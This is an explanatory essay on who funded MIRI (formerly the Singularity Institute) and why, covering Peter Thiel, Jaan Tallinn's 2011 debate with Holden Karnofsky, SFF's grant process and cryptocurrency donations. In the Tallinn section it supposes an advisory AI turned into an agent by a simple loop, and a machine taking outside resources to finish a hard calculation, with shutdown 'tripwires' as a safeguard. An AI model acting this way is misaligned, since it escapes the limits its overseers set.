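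Thiel did more for the institute than people usually do for a minor bet. He advised it, appeared at its conferences and kept giving for about a decade. Most likely he thought its subject was important and saw it as a long shot, like others he backed. His donations kept the institute going, though they were modest compared with his other gifts.

### What did Thiel say after he had stopped?

In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a student debating society, how his view of the institute had changed. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes his remarks. Thiel said that twenty years earlier, people in this circle had thought a computer smarter than any human would be dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work, but they were still hopeful. He remembered the institute as pushing an "accelerationist utopian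 technology" and wanting faster progress while being "a little bit careful".

Thiel said this had changed by 2015. When he got back in touch with some of the people involved, he felt that they were no longer pushing AI as fast as before. He thought the project had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", after the yearly festival in the Nevada desert. He sensed that its members had once wanted to improve humanity through technology but now wanted to slow technology down. He said Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 finally confirmed his suspicion.

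Thiel's objection became more political over the next two years. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post, transcribes part of his August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan. In it, Thiel took the danger seriously and found it plausible that companies would promise careful, ethical AI and then cut corners. He rejected the proposed remedy, global governance of computing power, which he said "sounds even worse". He disliked effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers) and "luddites", but he admitted that "this time around they are winning the arguments".

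In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) reported from leaked recordings that he described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the example of someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg, whom he paired with Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both spoken at the 2006 Summit, which Thiel moderated. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that he had repeated the lectures in Rome and co-written a second essay on the subject.

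### Does his explanation fit the record?

The Singularity Institute was already writing about the dangers of AI when Thiel arrived. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* four years earlier, and in May 2004 the institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), said that the institute's new director would gather resources to develop Friendly AI. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release for the event that Thiel moderated. The release lists "global catastrophic risks" from new technology as one of the institute's three fields of work. Bostrom's question for the day was whether superintelligence would help reduce threats to human existence.

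In May 2007, Thiel backed a fundraiser whose appeal, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, told donors that the institute existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) said that the money would support research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". A donor who cared mostly about the opportunity could read this as a plan to build AI, with safety as a condition. Thiel's later remark about being "a little bit careful" suggests that he read it that way, although he made it sixteen years after the fundraiser, when he had already turned against the people concerned.

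He was right that the institute moved away from wanting to build AI. Timelines Wiki collects the statements of purpose from its tax filings. In 2000 the purpose was to create a self-improving AI. From 2007 it was to develop a safe "Artificial General Intelligence", an AI about as versatile as a person, and to foster a community of AGI researchers. In 2008 the institute helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project to build one. In 2010 it changed its purpose to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013 it aimed to make sure that machines smarter than people had a good effect, and it would build one only "as necessary".

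Much of this change therefore came well before 2015. In the February 2011 conversation, Karnofsky suggested that the institute could prove its ability through patents or commercial products. The staff were reluctant, because spreading knowledge that helped people build general AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. The institute was already wary of speeding up AI, and Thiel had just supplied at least a third of its income for a year.

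Thiel also kept giving after MIRI turned to mathematics. In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit that year and backed another match that winter. Timelines Wiki dates the end of his support to 2015. A speaker's biography for the 2014–15 lecture series at SMU, a university in Texas, still describes him as funding the institute's AI research. However, it uses the name that MIRI had dropped two years earlier, so it may have been out of date.

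The political quarrel cannot explain why Thiel stopped giving, because it came later. In 2015 MIRI was working on theorems about ideal reasoners. Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs appeared in *Time* in March 2023, two months after the Oxford speech. Thiel may have noticed a change of mood among Yudkowsky's wider circle in 2015, since he spoke of people he knew rather than MIRI's published plans. But the charge that Yudkowsky wants a world government to stop science rests on much later events.

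Thiel may have had other reasons to stop. In December 2012, MIRI sold the Singularity Summit, the kind of public event where he had been most visible. He had also found more direct ways to back AI. The LessWrong post describes him as a major investor in the AI company DeepMind and a founding investor in OpenAI, which started in December 2015. Gizmodo argued that his theory of the Antichrist is self-serving because it condemns people who threaten his business interests. That may help explain what he says now, but it is weak evidence about his motives in 2015, when nobody at MIRI could have slowed DeepMind or OpenAI down.

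Thiel's support is weak evidence of why donors accepted the mathematics, because most of it came too early. About $1.1 million, two-thirds of his listed total, arrived while MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, and the agenda of December 2014 appeared near the end of his giving. MIRI also managed without him. Its contributions rose from $1.2 million in 2014 to $2.3 million in 2016, helped by Open Philanthropy's first grant and by other individuals who had begun to give while Thiel was still its most important donor.

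## Why did Jaan Tallinn fund research he could not assess?

Karnofsky spoke with Tallinn on 10 May 2011, when Tallinn had only recently started giving to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Kahn (2020) wrote in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger than any other technology investor.

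*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of a call, which Dario Amodei also joined, and the six weeks of emails that followed. Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI safe. Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research output. In his view, its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

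Tallinn wanted the institute to build tools next. His example was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally. But he admitted it was hard to put an exact value on such tools so far ahead of their use. He also said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, though he wanted it to think about how more money could widen the search for answers.

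### The argument, premise by premise

Tallinn made his case in pieces over the call and the emails. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. There is at least a 10% chance that humanity will die in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. There is at least a 10% chance that someone will build AGI within two decades, meaning by 2031.
3. If a machine becomes vastly more capable before people have time to react, they cannot correct or reverse the change.
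4. Only two to five research groups in the world are working on AI with safety in mind.
5. Working too early is therefore better than doing nothing.

Karnofsky thought the two-decade estimate was reasonable. To explain the danger, Tallinn argued that human intelligence had transformed the planet within 100,000 years, and that a machine as far above people as people are above insects would surely transform it again. He added that people had already wiped out many species as a side effect of their activity. He concluded that the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful.

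These premises are a reason for somebody to work on the problem, but they don't show that this team would make any difference. For that, Tallinn relied mainly on his judgment of the people. He told Karnofsky that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the institute's staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He had also looked for alternatives, and when he and Edwin Evans matched other people's gifts in the winter of 2010–11, he said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the challenge as seriously.

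Tallinn did give one technical reason for the mathematics. Harmful side effects are very hard to rule out in a system that can rewrite its own code, so he thought its builders would need a decision theory that stays consistent when the system reasons about itself.

Speaking in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said he had looked for bugs in the institute's arguments, as he would in a program, and had given the conclusion some weight if he found none. This is a good way to catch a confused argument, but it can't catch a clear one that starts from wrong assumptions about how people will build AI.

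### Why did he compare himself to a dying patient?

Karnofsky said that designing safety tools in 2011 was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he felt more like someone with a terminal disease than someone facing an ordinary technical challenge. Such a patient may try a treatment with poor odds because the alternative is death.

The comparison also led Tallinn to reject a test that Karnofsky had already proposed to the institute's staff. Karnofsky thought that if the institute had unique insights into AI, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software. Tallinn, who cared about the final result, said this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to be useful in some other area.

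That answers only part of Karnofsky's point. He thought the products would bring in money and prestige, but he also wanted them as a way to hold the institute accountable, and he said he was struggling to find a way to evaluate its team. Even if a cure doesn't need a second use, a patient choosing between doctors wants some early sign that a treatment works. Tallinn rejected products as one such sign and offered only his impression of the staff instead.

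The comparison also leaves out that a donor can spend the money on other people's problems, a point Karnofsky raised when he said there were other important problems to contend with. Nor does it account for the possibility that the research could do harm, as a treatment can make a patient worse.

### Would better tools make the work obsolete?

Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, people working with computers would outperform unaided people long before computers could manage alone. He thought a team with good but specialised AI could quickly redo the institute's research and then go much further. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level.

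This objection is strongest against research that becomes useful only when AGI is close. By then, society will have better tools for that research than ever before. If Karnofsky was right, a theorem from 2011 would save its future users very little time.

Tallinn agreed that this could happen, but said Karnofsky needed a plausible account of how such a team would form. In his experience, developers of specialised AI were usually unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew of it had often learned of it through the institute. He also thought the institute's work made it more likely that safety-conscious people would build the first AGI.

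That is a better argument for spreading the warning than for doing mathematics. In a LessWrong discussion, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), one reader argued that if a philosopher AI could outdo the institute's research, 99% of the institute's value lay in identifying the problem, which it had already done. Tallinn had told Karnofsky much the same about the institute's past. He still said tools were clearly more valuable than awareness, so he was funding the part of its work with the weaker record.

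### Was there a bomb at all?

Tallinn described the institute's task as defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted this whole picture and thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. He thought there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what people expected, and that the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have no useful ideas to offer the bomb squad.

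Amodei also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might change everyone's opinion about intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups. Amodei's warning has proved largely right. The field turned to deep learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers expected MIRI's agenda to be of little help there.

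### Could advanced AI simply give advice?

Most of the emails concern a third possibility, which Karnofsky called the "Google Maps" AGI. A user tells the program what they want, and it predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome against that goal and reports the best plan. It does not carry out the plan, just as Google Maps does not drive the car. Only the prediction step has to exceed what people and computers can already do.

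Karnofsky thought such a program would be extremely dangerous if its owner were greedy or malicious, because the owner could use it to design weapons and take over the world. In his view, the institute's work would not matter in that case, because such an owner would have no interest in research on friendly AI. Nor would it matter if the owner were well-meaning and accepted oversight from others, because that owner would be safe without the research.

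Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then does it. His example was a loop that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He added that developers would be tempted to ask the program for improvements to its own code, and that a machine trying to answer a very hard question might take over resources in the outside world to finish the calculation.

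Karnofsky was not persuaded, because people predict the results of actions without performing them, and he saw no reason a computer could not do the same. He also thought that a program clever enough to improve itself could probably already give its owner whatever they wanted, so the owner would have little reason to risk letting it improve itself.

By late June, Tallinn had reduced Karnofsky's view to three conditions: the first AGI would be an adviser, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. He put the chance of all three being true below 10% because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% once he considered other evidence.

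Having three conditions doesn't by itself explain such a low figure. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, there is a 73% chance that all three hold. The total falls below 10% only if the geometric average of their chances is below about 46%, so Tallinn must have thought the conditions were, on average, more likely to fail than hold. That is a judgment about how people will build and use AI, and programming skill gives a donor little special authority on it.

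Tallinn thought this disagreement alone explained why the two men valued the institute differently. Karnofsky replied the same day that his main scenario was specialised AI overtaking the institute's work first, not the adviser. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong. Tallinn had set specialised AI aside two days earlier to keep the discussion focused, so the published exchange ends before he had fully answered Karnofsky's main objection.

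### How much depends on staying relevant?

A rough calculation shows why the two could agree on so much and still disagree about funding. The world had about seven billion people in 2011, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would mean an expected loss of 700 million lives. Suppose $1 million of extra research would reduce this loss by one part in 100,000, or 7,000 lives, if the research is still relevant when AGI arrives. The expected number of lives saved is then 7,000 times the chance that it stays relevant. Suppose also that another charity can save a life for $3,000.

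| Chance that the research stays relevant | Expected lives saved per $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | $286 |
| 10% | 700 | $1,429 |
| 5% | 350 | $2,857 |
| 1% | 70 | $14,286 |

The research is the better use of money if its chance of staying relevant is above about 4.8%. Karnofsky thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that other developments would make the work irrelevant, which suggests a figure near the bottom of the table. Tallinn never gave an overall number, but he called the possibility that the work would matter "very real". Doubling the chance of disaster to 20% would only halve the cost per life, whereas moving from the bottom row to the top divides it by fifty.

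However, the one part in 100,000 is also an invented figure, and it matters just as much. If the true effect were ten times larger, research with a 1% chance of staying relevant would still beat the other charity. To estimate that effect, a donor would need to know something about the research and how it might be used, and Tallinn said he lacked that knowledge. The calculation also leaves out any harm the research might do and any effect on future generations, though counting future generations would make the research look better.

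Tallinn avoids the problem by comparing the research with doing nothing. If the alternative saves nobody, any positive chance of saving people is enough, as long as the work does no harm. Karnofsky was comparing the institute with other good causes, so his choice depended on how large the chance was. He was willing to change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if enough people who should understand the subject better than he did agreed with the institute.

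### From his own gifts to other people's judgment

Tallinn first gave to the institute directly. By his account in 2018, he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over about ten years. He gave a little money to start with to smart people who shared his aims and wanted to work on threats to human survival, then gave more if they stayed, grew and became productive. This approach rewards a group for lasting, but a group can be productive for years while working on the wrong problem.

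In 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more. He said, half-jokingly, that there was a significant chance the economy would not survive human-level AI, and that there was no point in still having a fortune when money lost its meaning. He needed help to give on that scale, so he asked the charity BERI, whose founders had meant it to assist research institutions, whether it could assist him. He described the result as an attempt to "institutionalize" him. By 2018 he could not easily give BERI more, because his share of its funding would have become too large.

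The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then became the main public route for Tallinn's donations. Its first announced round, at the end of 2019, distributed about $2 million, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A round in early 2020, funded by Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and SFF, included a grant to MIRI, according to an abstract of SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations*.

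In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn also publicly committed to a minimum amount of grants for each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) reports $22 million in grants for 2021, against a commitment of $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million for 2024, against a commitment of $42 million.

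### How does SFF turn opinions into grants?

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". An applicant normally needs a speculation grant first, which is an advance that people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve. Tallinn then appoints a group of recommenders, who read the applications and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant.

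In the late-2021 round, recommenders entered three numbers for every applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how steeply the value falls in between. Together these describe a curve. The recommenders met several times to discuss their disagreements and revise the numbers. Tallinn sets a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct more of his money. Software then works out the grants. In 2021 it gave each recommender's virtual stand-in repeated turns to assign $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender thought could use it best. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could make final adjustments to the results.

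For example, suppose Anna and Ben each control $100,000 and can fund a mathematics group or a policy group. Anna scores the first dollar for mathematics at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and every dollar for policy at 5. Mathematics scores above policy until it has received $100,000, so her whole budget goes there. Ben scores mathematics at zero and policy at 6, so he funds only policy. If SFF averaged their scores instead, mathematics would start at 5 points and policy would have 5.5, so all the money would go to policy.

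One enthusiast can therefore fund work that everyone else doubts. When Open Philanthropy averaged its committee's votes on the size of a grant, each sceptic made the grant smaller. An SFF sceptic can spend their own share elsewhere but cannot reduce an enthusiast's share. The SFF's system suits research whose value nobody can demonstrate, because its supporters do not need to convince the majority.

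The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders, most of whom it names, recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, mostly as a matching pledge. They worked in three groups called tracks. The three on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, accounted for 97% of the money, and the six on the Main Track for $46,000. Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, worked for MIRI. SFF's rules in 2021 barred recommenders from funding an organisation where they had a conflict of interest.

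SFF also added a simulated recommender that year, which used the average of everyone's scores and directed about a tenth of the money. None of that tenth went to MIRI. This may not mean that the average recommender thought poorly of MIRI, since a large grant from one recommender gives the others less reason to add more. But the Eisenstat Research Program, which receives part of its money through MIRI, got a total of $593,000 from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the simulated recommender.

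With SFF, Tallinn has to decide whose judgment to trust, but he no longer has to assess the research himself. He made the same kind of decision in 2011, when he vouched for the institute's staff. Now, however, several people examine each application and challenge one another's estimates.

### How have his priorities changed?

In 2011 Tallinn worried mainly about a machine that improves itself too quickly for anyone to react. By 2018 he still took that seriously but was less certain. He thought deep learning might instead produce machines of roughly human ability that did not understand their own workings and so could not suddenly redesign themselves. Even so, people would no longer be the best planners on Earth, which could make the world unstable. He said he missed the days of "one fairly crisp idea". If the first powerful machines don't rewrite themselves, one of his original reasons for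 wanting a new decision theory is weaker.

He also became more interested in controlling how companies build AI. Palladium titled its 2019 interview with him *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. His published priorities later included legal liability for AI developers, certification of data centres, speed limits on development and a global off-switch. SFF expected to distribute $4.1 million in a separate 2024 round for safeguards built into computer hardware.

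At the same time, he invested in AI companies and worked with them. He joined the first funding round of Anthropic, the company Amodei co-founded, after discussing the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky. He later described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He accepted criticism of this as fair, but argued that well-known founders could easily raise money elsewhere. He also supported a research fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

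In April 2025 a reader asked Tallinn whether he had an "end game plan" for his giving. He said he had none, because he was very unsure how much time was left, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. He also said that much of his money had gone to the San Francisco Bay Area because, when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived there, apart from a few people in Oxford. His early support for MIRI therefore depended partly on how few choices he had, as the fourth premise of his 2011 argument implied.

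By 2025 Tallinn had far more choices, and applicants were competing so hard for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that he called it "ridiculously contested". For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The grants are only a rough guide to Tallinn's own views. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may depart from his priorities and sometimes do, according to an SFF explanation reposted by Granted AI. Dustin Moskovitz also joined him as a funder in 2026. SFF's main list for that year includes no general grant to MIRI. Tallinn's share of the funding was a combined $102,000 for the Eisenstat programme and a network of agent foundations researchers, and $1,017,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

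## How did cryptocurrency gains reach MIRI, and what did they change?

People who had made money from cryptocurrency gave MIRI some of their coins, most of which it sold for dollars. Counting only the years with a published figure, these gifts made up about 44% of what MIRI received from 2013 to 2021, compared with 30% from institutional grants. Five people gave nearly all of the coins, and only one of them has a recorded reason for choosing MIRI.

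### Jed McCaleb's Ripple

The first large gift came in the winter of 2013–14 from Jed McCaleb, who had founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and the Ripple network. He gave XRP, Ripple's currency, worth $525,000 at the exchange rate at the time, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). That was a third of MIRI's contributions for the year and three-quarters of what it had spent in 2013. Each coin was worth about two cents, so he must have given around 25 million of them.

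MIRI (2014) wrote that it had more of the cryptocurrency XRP than it made sense to hold, and offered some to its supporters. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said it was also converting some into dollars and bitcoin and keeping a significant part as an investment.

MIRI gained at first by waiting to sell its XRP. The price rose sharply soon after the gift, and by late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the coins for about $227,000, roughly 1.7 times what those coins were worth when MIRI received them. But ProPublica's summary of the 2014 tax filing lists a loss of $129,329 on sales of assets. The summary doesn't identify the assets, but they may have included some of the remaining XRP, sold after the price fell.

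MIRI has kept other coins for much longer. At the end of 2025 it held 979,542 lumens, the currency of McCaleb's Stellar network. Figures in MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* imply that they lost about 40% of their value that year, although they were still worth more than when MIRI received them.

CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* gives McCaleb's reason for donating second-hand, by quoting Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser said he had asked McCaleb for advice on accepting XRP, and McCaleb answered that he was already thinking of giving some. Muehlhauser hadn't known that McCaleb was "a fan of MIRI's research", but "it turns out that he is".

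This is the clearest link between a cryptocurrency fortune and MIRI's research, but the evidence for it comes from the man who received the money. He did not say which research McCaleb liked or whether McCaleb tried to judge its usefulness. McCaleb may simply have found the subject interesting, since CoinDesk describes him as interested in AI and the Singularity.

MIRI said that McCaleb's gift and the winter fundraiser together should pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team. By April 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers. The gift therefore helped pay for the start of the mathematical programme, before most of its results.

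### The boom of 2017

MIRI received $1.01 million in ether from an anonymous investor on 30 May 2017. *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) calls the gift a surprise. Seven months later, near the end of MIRI's December fundraiser, Vitalik Buterin gave ether worth about $764,000. MIRI's *fundraising success* (2018) ranks his gift as the third-largest single contribution MIRI had received by then.

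Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of MIRI's contributions that year, and two-thirds of what it raised in December. Four sources supplied almost all of this money, though MIRI credited the generosity of "the cryptocurrency community". The four were the anonymous investor, Buterin, Christian Calderon, and a group of poker players who matched other people's gifts. There is no record of why Calderon or the anonymous investor gave.

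Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, and gifts of cryptocurrency to MIRI fell by $1.2 million, to 23% of contributions. Holders of cryptocurrency gave only about 6% of the money raised in that year's winter drive, which MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes to the lower prices. Yet in 2018 MIRI also received what was then its largest gift from an individual, $1.02 million from a person it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". MIRI (2018) did not specify whether this gift was made in ether, but it probably was, because MIRI received about $1.2 million in cryptocurrency that year and no other known gift could account for most of that.

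Small holders of ether did take part, through a matching event that the company WeTrust ran in November 2018. It used a formula that Buterin had designed with the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig to reward broad support. The basic version takes the square root of each gift to a charity, adds the roots together and squares the total. If one person gives 16 ether, the result is 16, so the matching fund adds nothing. If sixteen people give 1 ether each, the result is 256, and the fund tries to add the remaining 240.

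WeTrust used its own variant of the formula. MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and over 91% of the matching money. But its total from the event was a little over $31,000, about 3% of what the second anonymous investor gave that year. According to MIRI's list of donors, Alameda Research, the trading firm founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, gave a total of $132,226, also much less than the main investors gave.

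### What did MIRI do with the windfall?

MIRI had expected to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, but with the extra money it spent just over $3.75 million. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the largest share of the extra money went to recruitment. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers, and spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, offering pay that could compete with their other options.

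MIRI also spent about $300,000 on finding, renovating and furnishing a larger office, including rent from before the move. It raised the salaries of some staff it had been paying well below market rates.

Most of this was investment in a bigger team for MIRI's newer research, which was easier to hire for than agent foundations.

The money also arrived whether or not MIRI had results to show. MIRI rated its public work in 2018 at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale in all five areas, and missed its forecasts in three of them. More of that year's research stayed unpublished than MIRI's forecaster had expected.

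### The two gifts of May 2021

The largest gift in MIRI's history was 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Owners of this token vote on the rules of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency meant to keep a steady value. MIRI announced the gift in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, along with a surprise gift from Vitalik Buterin of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts made up about 79% of MIRI's contributions in 2021.

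The MKR probably lost about 3% of its value before MIRI could sell it. MIRI records coins at their market value on the day they arrive, and its accounts later showed $492,468 more left from the gift than the sale price implies. Its 2021 tax filing shows a loss of almost the same size, $495,133, on sales of assets.

The MKR donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. The table compares these sums with MIRI's total spending. The 2025 sum comes from MIRI's accounts and is higher than the $5.6 million MIRI announced because of how it valued the tokens.

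| Year | Became available from the MKR gift | MIRI's total spending | Gift as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.5 million | $6.81 million | 37% |
| 2022 | $2.5 million | $5.33 million | 47% |
| 2023 | $2.5 million | $6.88 million | 36% |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | $6.51 million | 38% |
| 2025 | $6.1 million | $7.66 million | 79% |

MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant, but the MKR donor didn't have to decide later whether to renew it, because MIRI already had all the money. Open Philanthropy's largest grant covered two years, after which its staff had to decide whether to give MIRI another. The only conditions MIRI announced for the MKR donation were dates, so it didn't have to publish anything, pass a review or keep working on mathematics before the next $2.5 million became available.

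This kind of support helps theoretical research. A mathematician may need years to find out whether an idea works, and an organisation that must impress donors every December has a reason to choose problems that yield quick papers. The yearly limit also made it harder for MIRI to spend the whole gift quickly on hiring. MIRI did not report why the donor wanted the limit, which may have been for either of these reasons or for another.

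The disadvantage is that MIRI had less need to persuade anyone that its work was useful. This one gift made $7.5 million available from 2022 to 2024, more than twice the $3.4 million that MIRI raised from everyone else. Based on the figures in MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), donor-restricted money, nearly all of it from the MKR, made up almost half of MIRI's net assets at the end of 2022. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). If donors had lost confidence in the research during those years, it would have had little effect on MIRI.

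As far as MIRI's announcement shows, the donor also set no purpose for the money, so the final and largest part could help pay for the 2025 public campaign. The donor may approve of that use but has not commented publicly.

### Which investor gave the MKR?

MIRI's own pages conflict on who this donor is. Its 2021 announcement identifies the donor as the investor who gave $1.01 million in ether in 2017. Its transparency page lists one anonymous investor for 2018 and 2021 and "a different" one for 2017, which would make the donor the second anonymous investor, the Canadian who gave $1.02 million.

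MIRI may have confused two anonymous donors who gave almost the same amount a year apart. It wrote the announcement when the gift was new, and the writer presumably knew the donor's history. But MIRI's donor page already listed the donor under 2018 and 2021 in November 2024, and MIRI has had plenty of time to correct a mistake. The page is somewhat more likely to be right because MIRI keeps it up to date, but the published record isn't enough to be sure.

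The answer hardly affects the donor's total, because either way one person gave about $16.6 million and another gave about $1 million. In both cases, the donor also lived outside the United States, at least at the time of the earlier gift. MIRI counted the $1.01 million from 2017 as international support and placed the second investor in Canada.

### How much does US tax law explain?

US law treats cryptocurrency as property, much like shares, so people who sell coins at a profit owe tax on the profit. If they instead give the coins to a public charity such as MIRI, they don't owe that tax. If they have held the coins for more than a year, they can also deduct the full market value from their taxable income. The charity pays no tax when it sells the coins.

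Suppose a donor bought coins for $10,000 several years ago and they are now worth $1 million. The donor pays the top federal tax rates of 2021, 23.8% on long-term investment gains and 37% on other income, and has enough income to use the whole charitable deduction.

| | Give the coins to MIRI | Sell the coins and give MIRI what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the $990,000 profit | $0 | $235,620 |
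| MIRI receives | $1,000,000 | $764,380 |
| Income tax saved through the deduction | $370,000 | $282,821 |
| Cost to the donor, compared with selling the coins and keeping the money | $394,380 | $481,559 |

Giving the coins directly provides MIRI with 31% more money and saves the donor about $87,000. The benefit grows with the profit, so it is largest for people who bought early and give during a boom. A donor who has held the coins for a year or less benefits much less, because they can deduct only the $10,000 the coins cost. Each year, a donor can deduct such gifts only up to 30% of their income and can carry the rest forward for five years, so someone with a fortune in coins and a modest salary might never use the full deduction.

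Tax law can therefore explain why American holders gave coins instead of dollars, and perhaps why they gave in a particular year, but not why they picked MIRI, since giving to any US public charity would have saved them the same amount. The saving also doesn't make giving profitable, as the donor in the example still ends up $394,380 poorer.

It also explains little about the biggest gifts, since both anonymous investors lived abroad. They could still have owed US tax, for instance as American citizens, but nothing suggests they did. The Canadian investor made the 2018 gift through a fund set up to give Canadians a tax benefit in Canada, so tax may have influenced that gift. Buterin, who grew up in Canada, may not have paid US tax either.

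### Did the gifts follow prices?

MIRI wrote in 2026 that it had historically seen "substantial support from crypto-linked donors during boom years". The dates of two donors' gifts mostly fit that pattern. *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, a December 2013 appeal, invited gifts of bitcoin and XRP and pointed out that both had just jumped in value. McCaleb gave around that time. Buterin's first large gift came in December 2017, which MIRI described as a market high.

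Buterin gave his ether in 2021, when it was worth about $4,170 a coin. That was almost six times the year's low, which was about $720 judging by Jaan Tallinn's pledge for that year, which depended on ether's lowest price.

Higher coin prices explain some of this pattern, because they raise the dollar value of a gift even if the donor is no more generous. At the year's lowest price, Buterin's 1,050 ether would have been worth $756,000, about the same as his 2017 gift.

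Cryptocurrency gifts did not always coincide with high prices. The second anonymous investor gave $1.02 million in 2018, when prices were falling, and another Ethereum investor gave in 2026, after a slump in late 2025. The best counterexample is 2024. Tallinn's pledge implies that ether never fell below about $2,100 that year, nearly three times its 2021 low, yet MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists only $9,998 in donated coins.

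Holders could have sold their coins first and given dollars, but that can't account for much, because all of MIRI's contributions other than grants came to $173,568 in 2024. MIRI wasn't holding fundraisers, it still had large reserves, and its work had changed. Any of these could have kept donors away.

High prices gave a few people a great deal of money to give away, but those people still had to care about MIRI. There were too few large gifts to measure how much the price mattered. The timing counts against the explanation that donors were responding to new theorems, though logical induction, which MIRI published in September 2016, might have played a part in the first seven-figure gift eight months later, in 2017. In May 2021 MIRI was about to present another result, Garrabrant's work on "finite factored sets", but neither donor is known to have mentioned it.

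### What is known of Buterin's reasons?

Buterin's 2021 gift was a small part of a larger giveaway. The makers of several joke currencies, including Shiba Inu (SHIB), had sent him huge amounts of their coins as a publicity stunt, expecting him never to sell. In May 2021 he began selling some and giving a lot away. He sent 13,292 ether to GiveWell, nearly thirteen times what he gave MIRI, and SHIB nominally worth about $1 billion to a fund for Covid relief in India. Several effective altruists had tried to reach him in the days before to suggest such gifts, but they were unsure whether they had influenced him.

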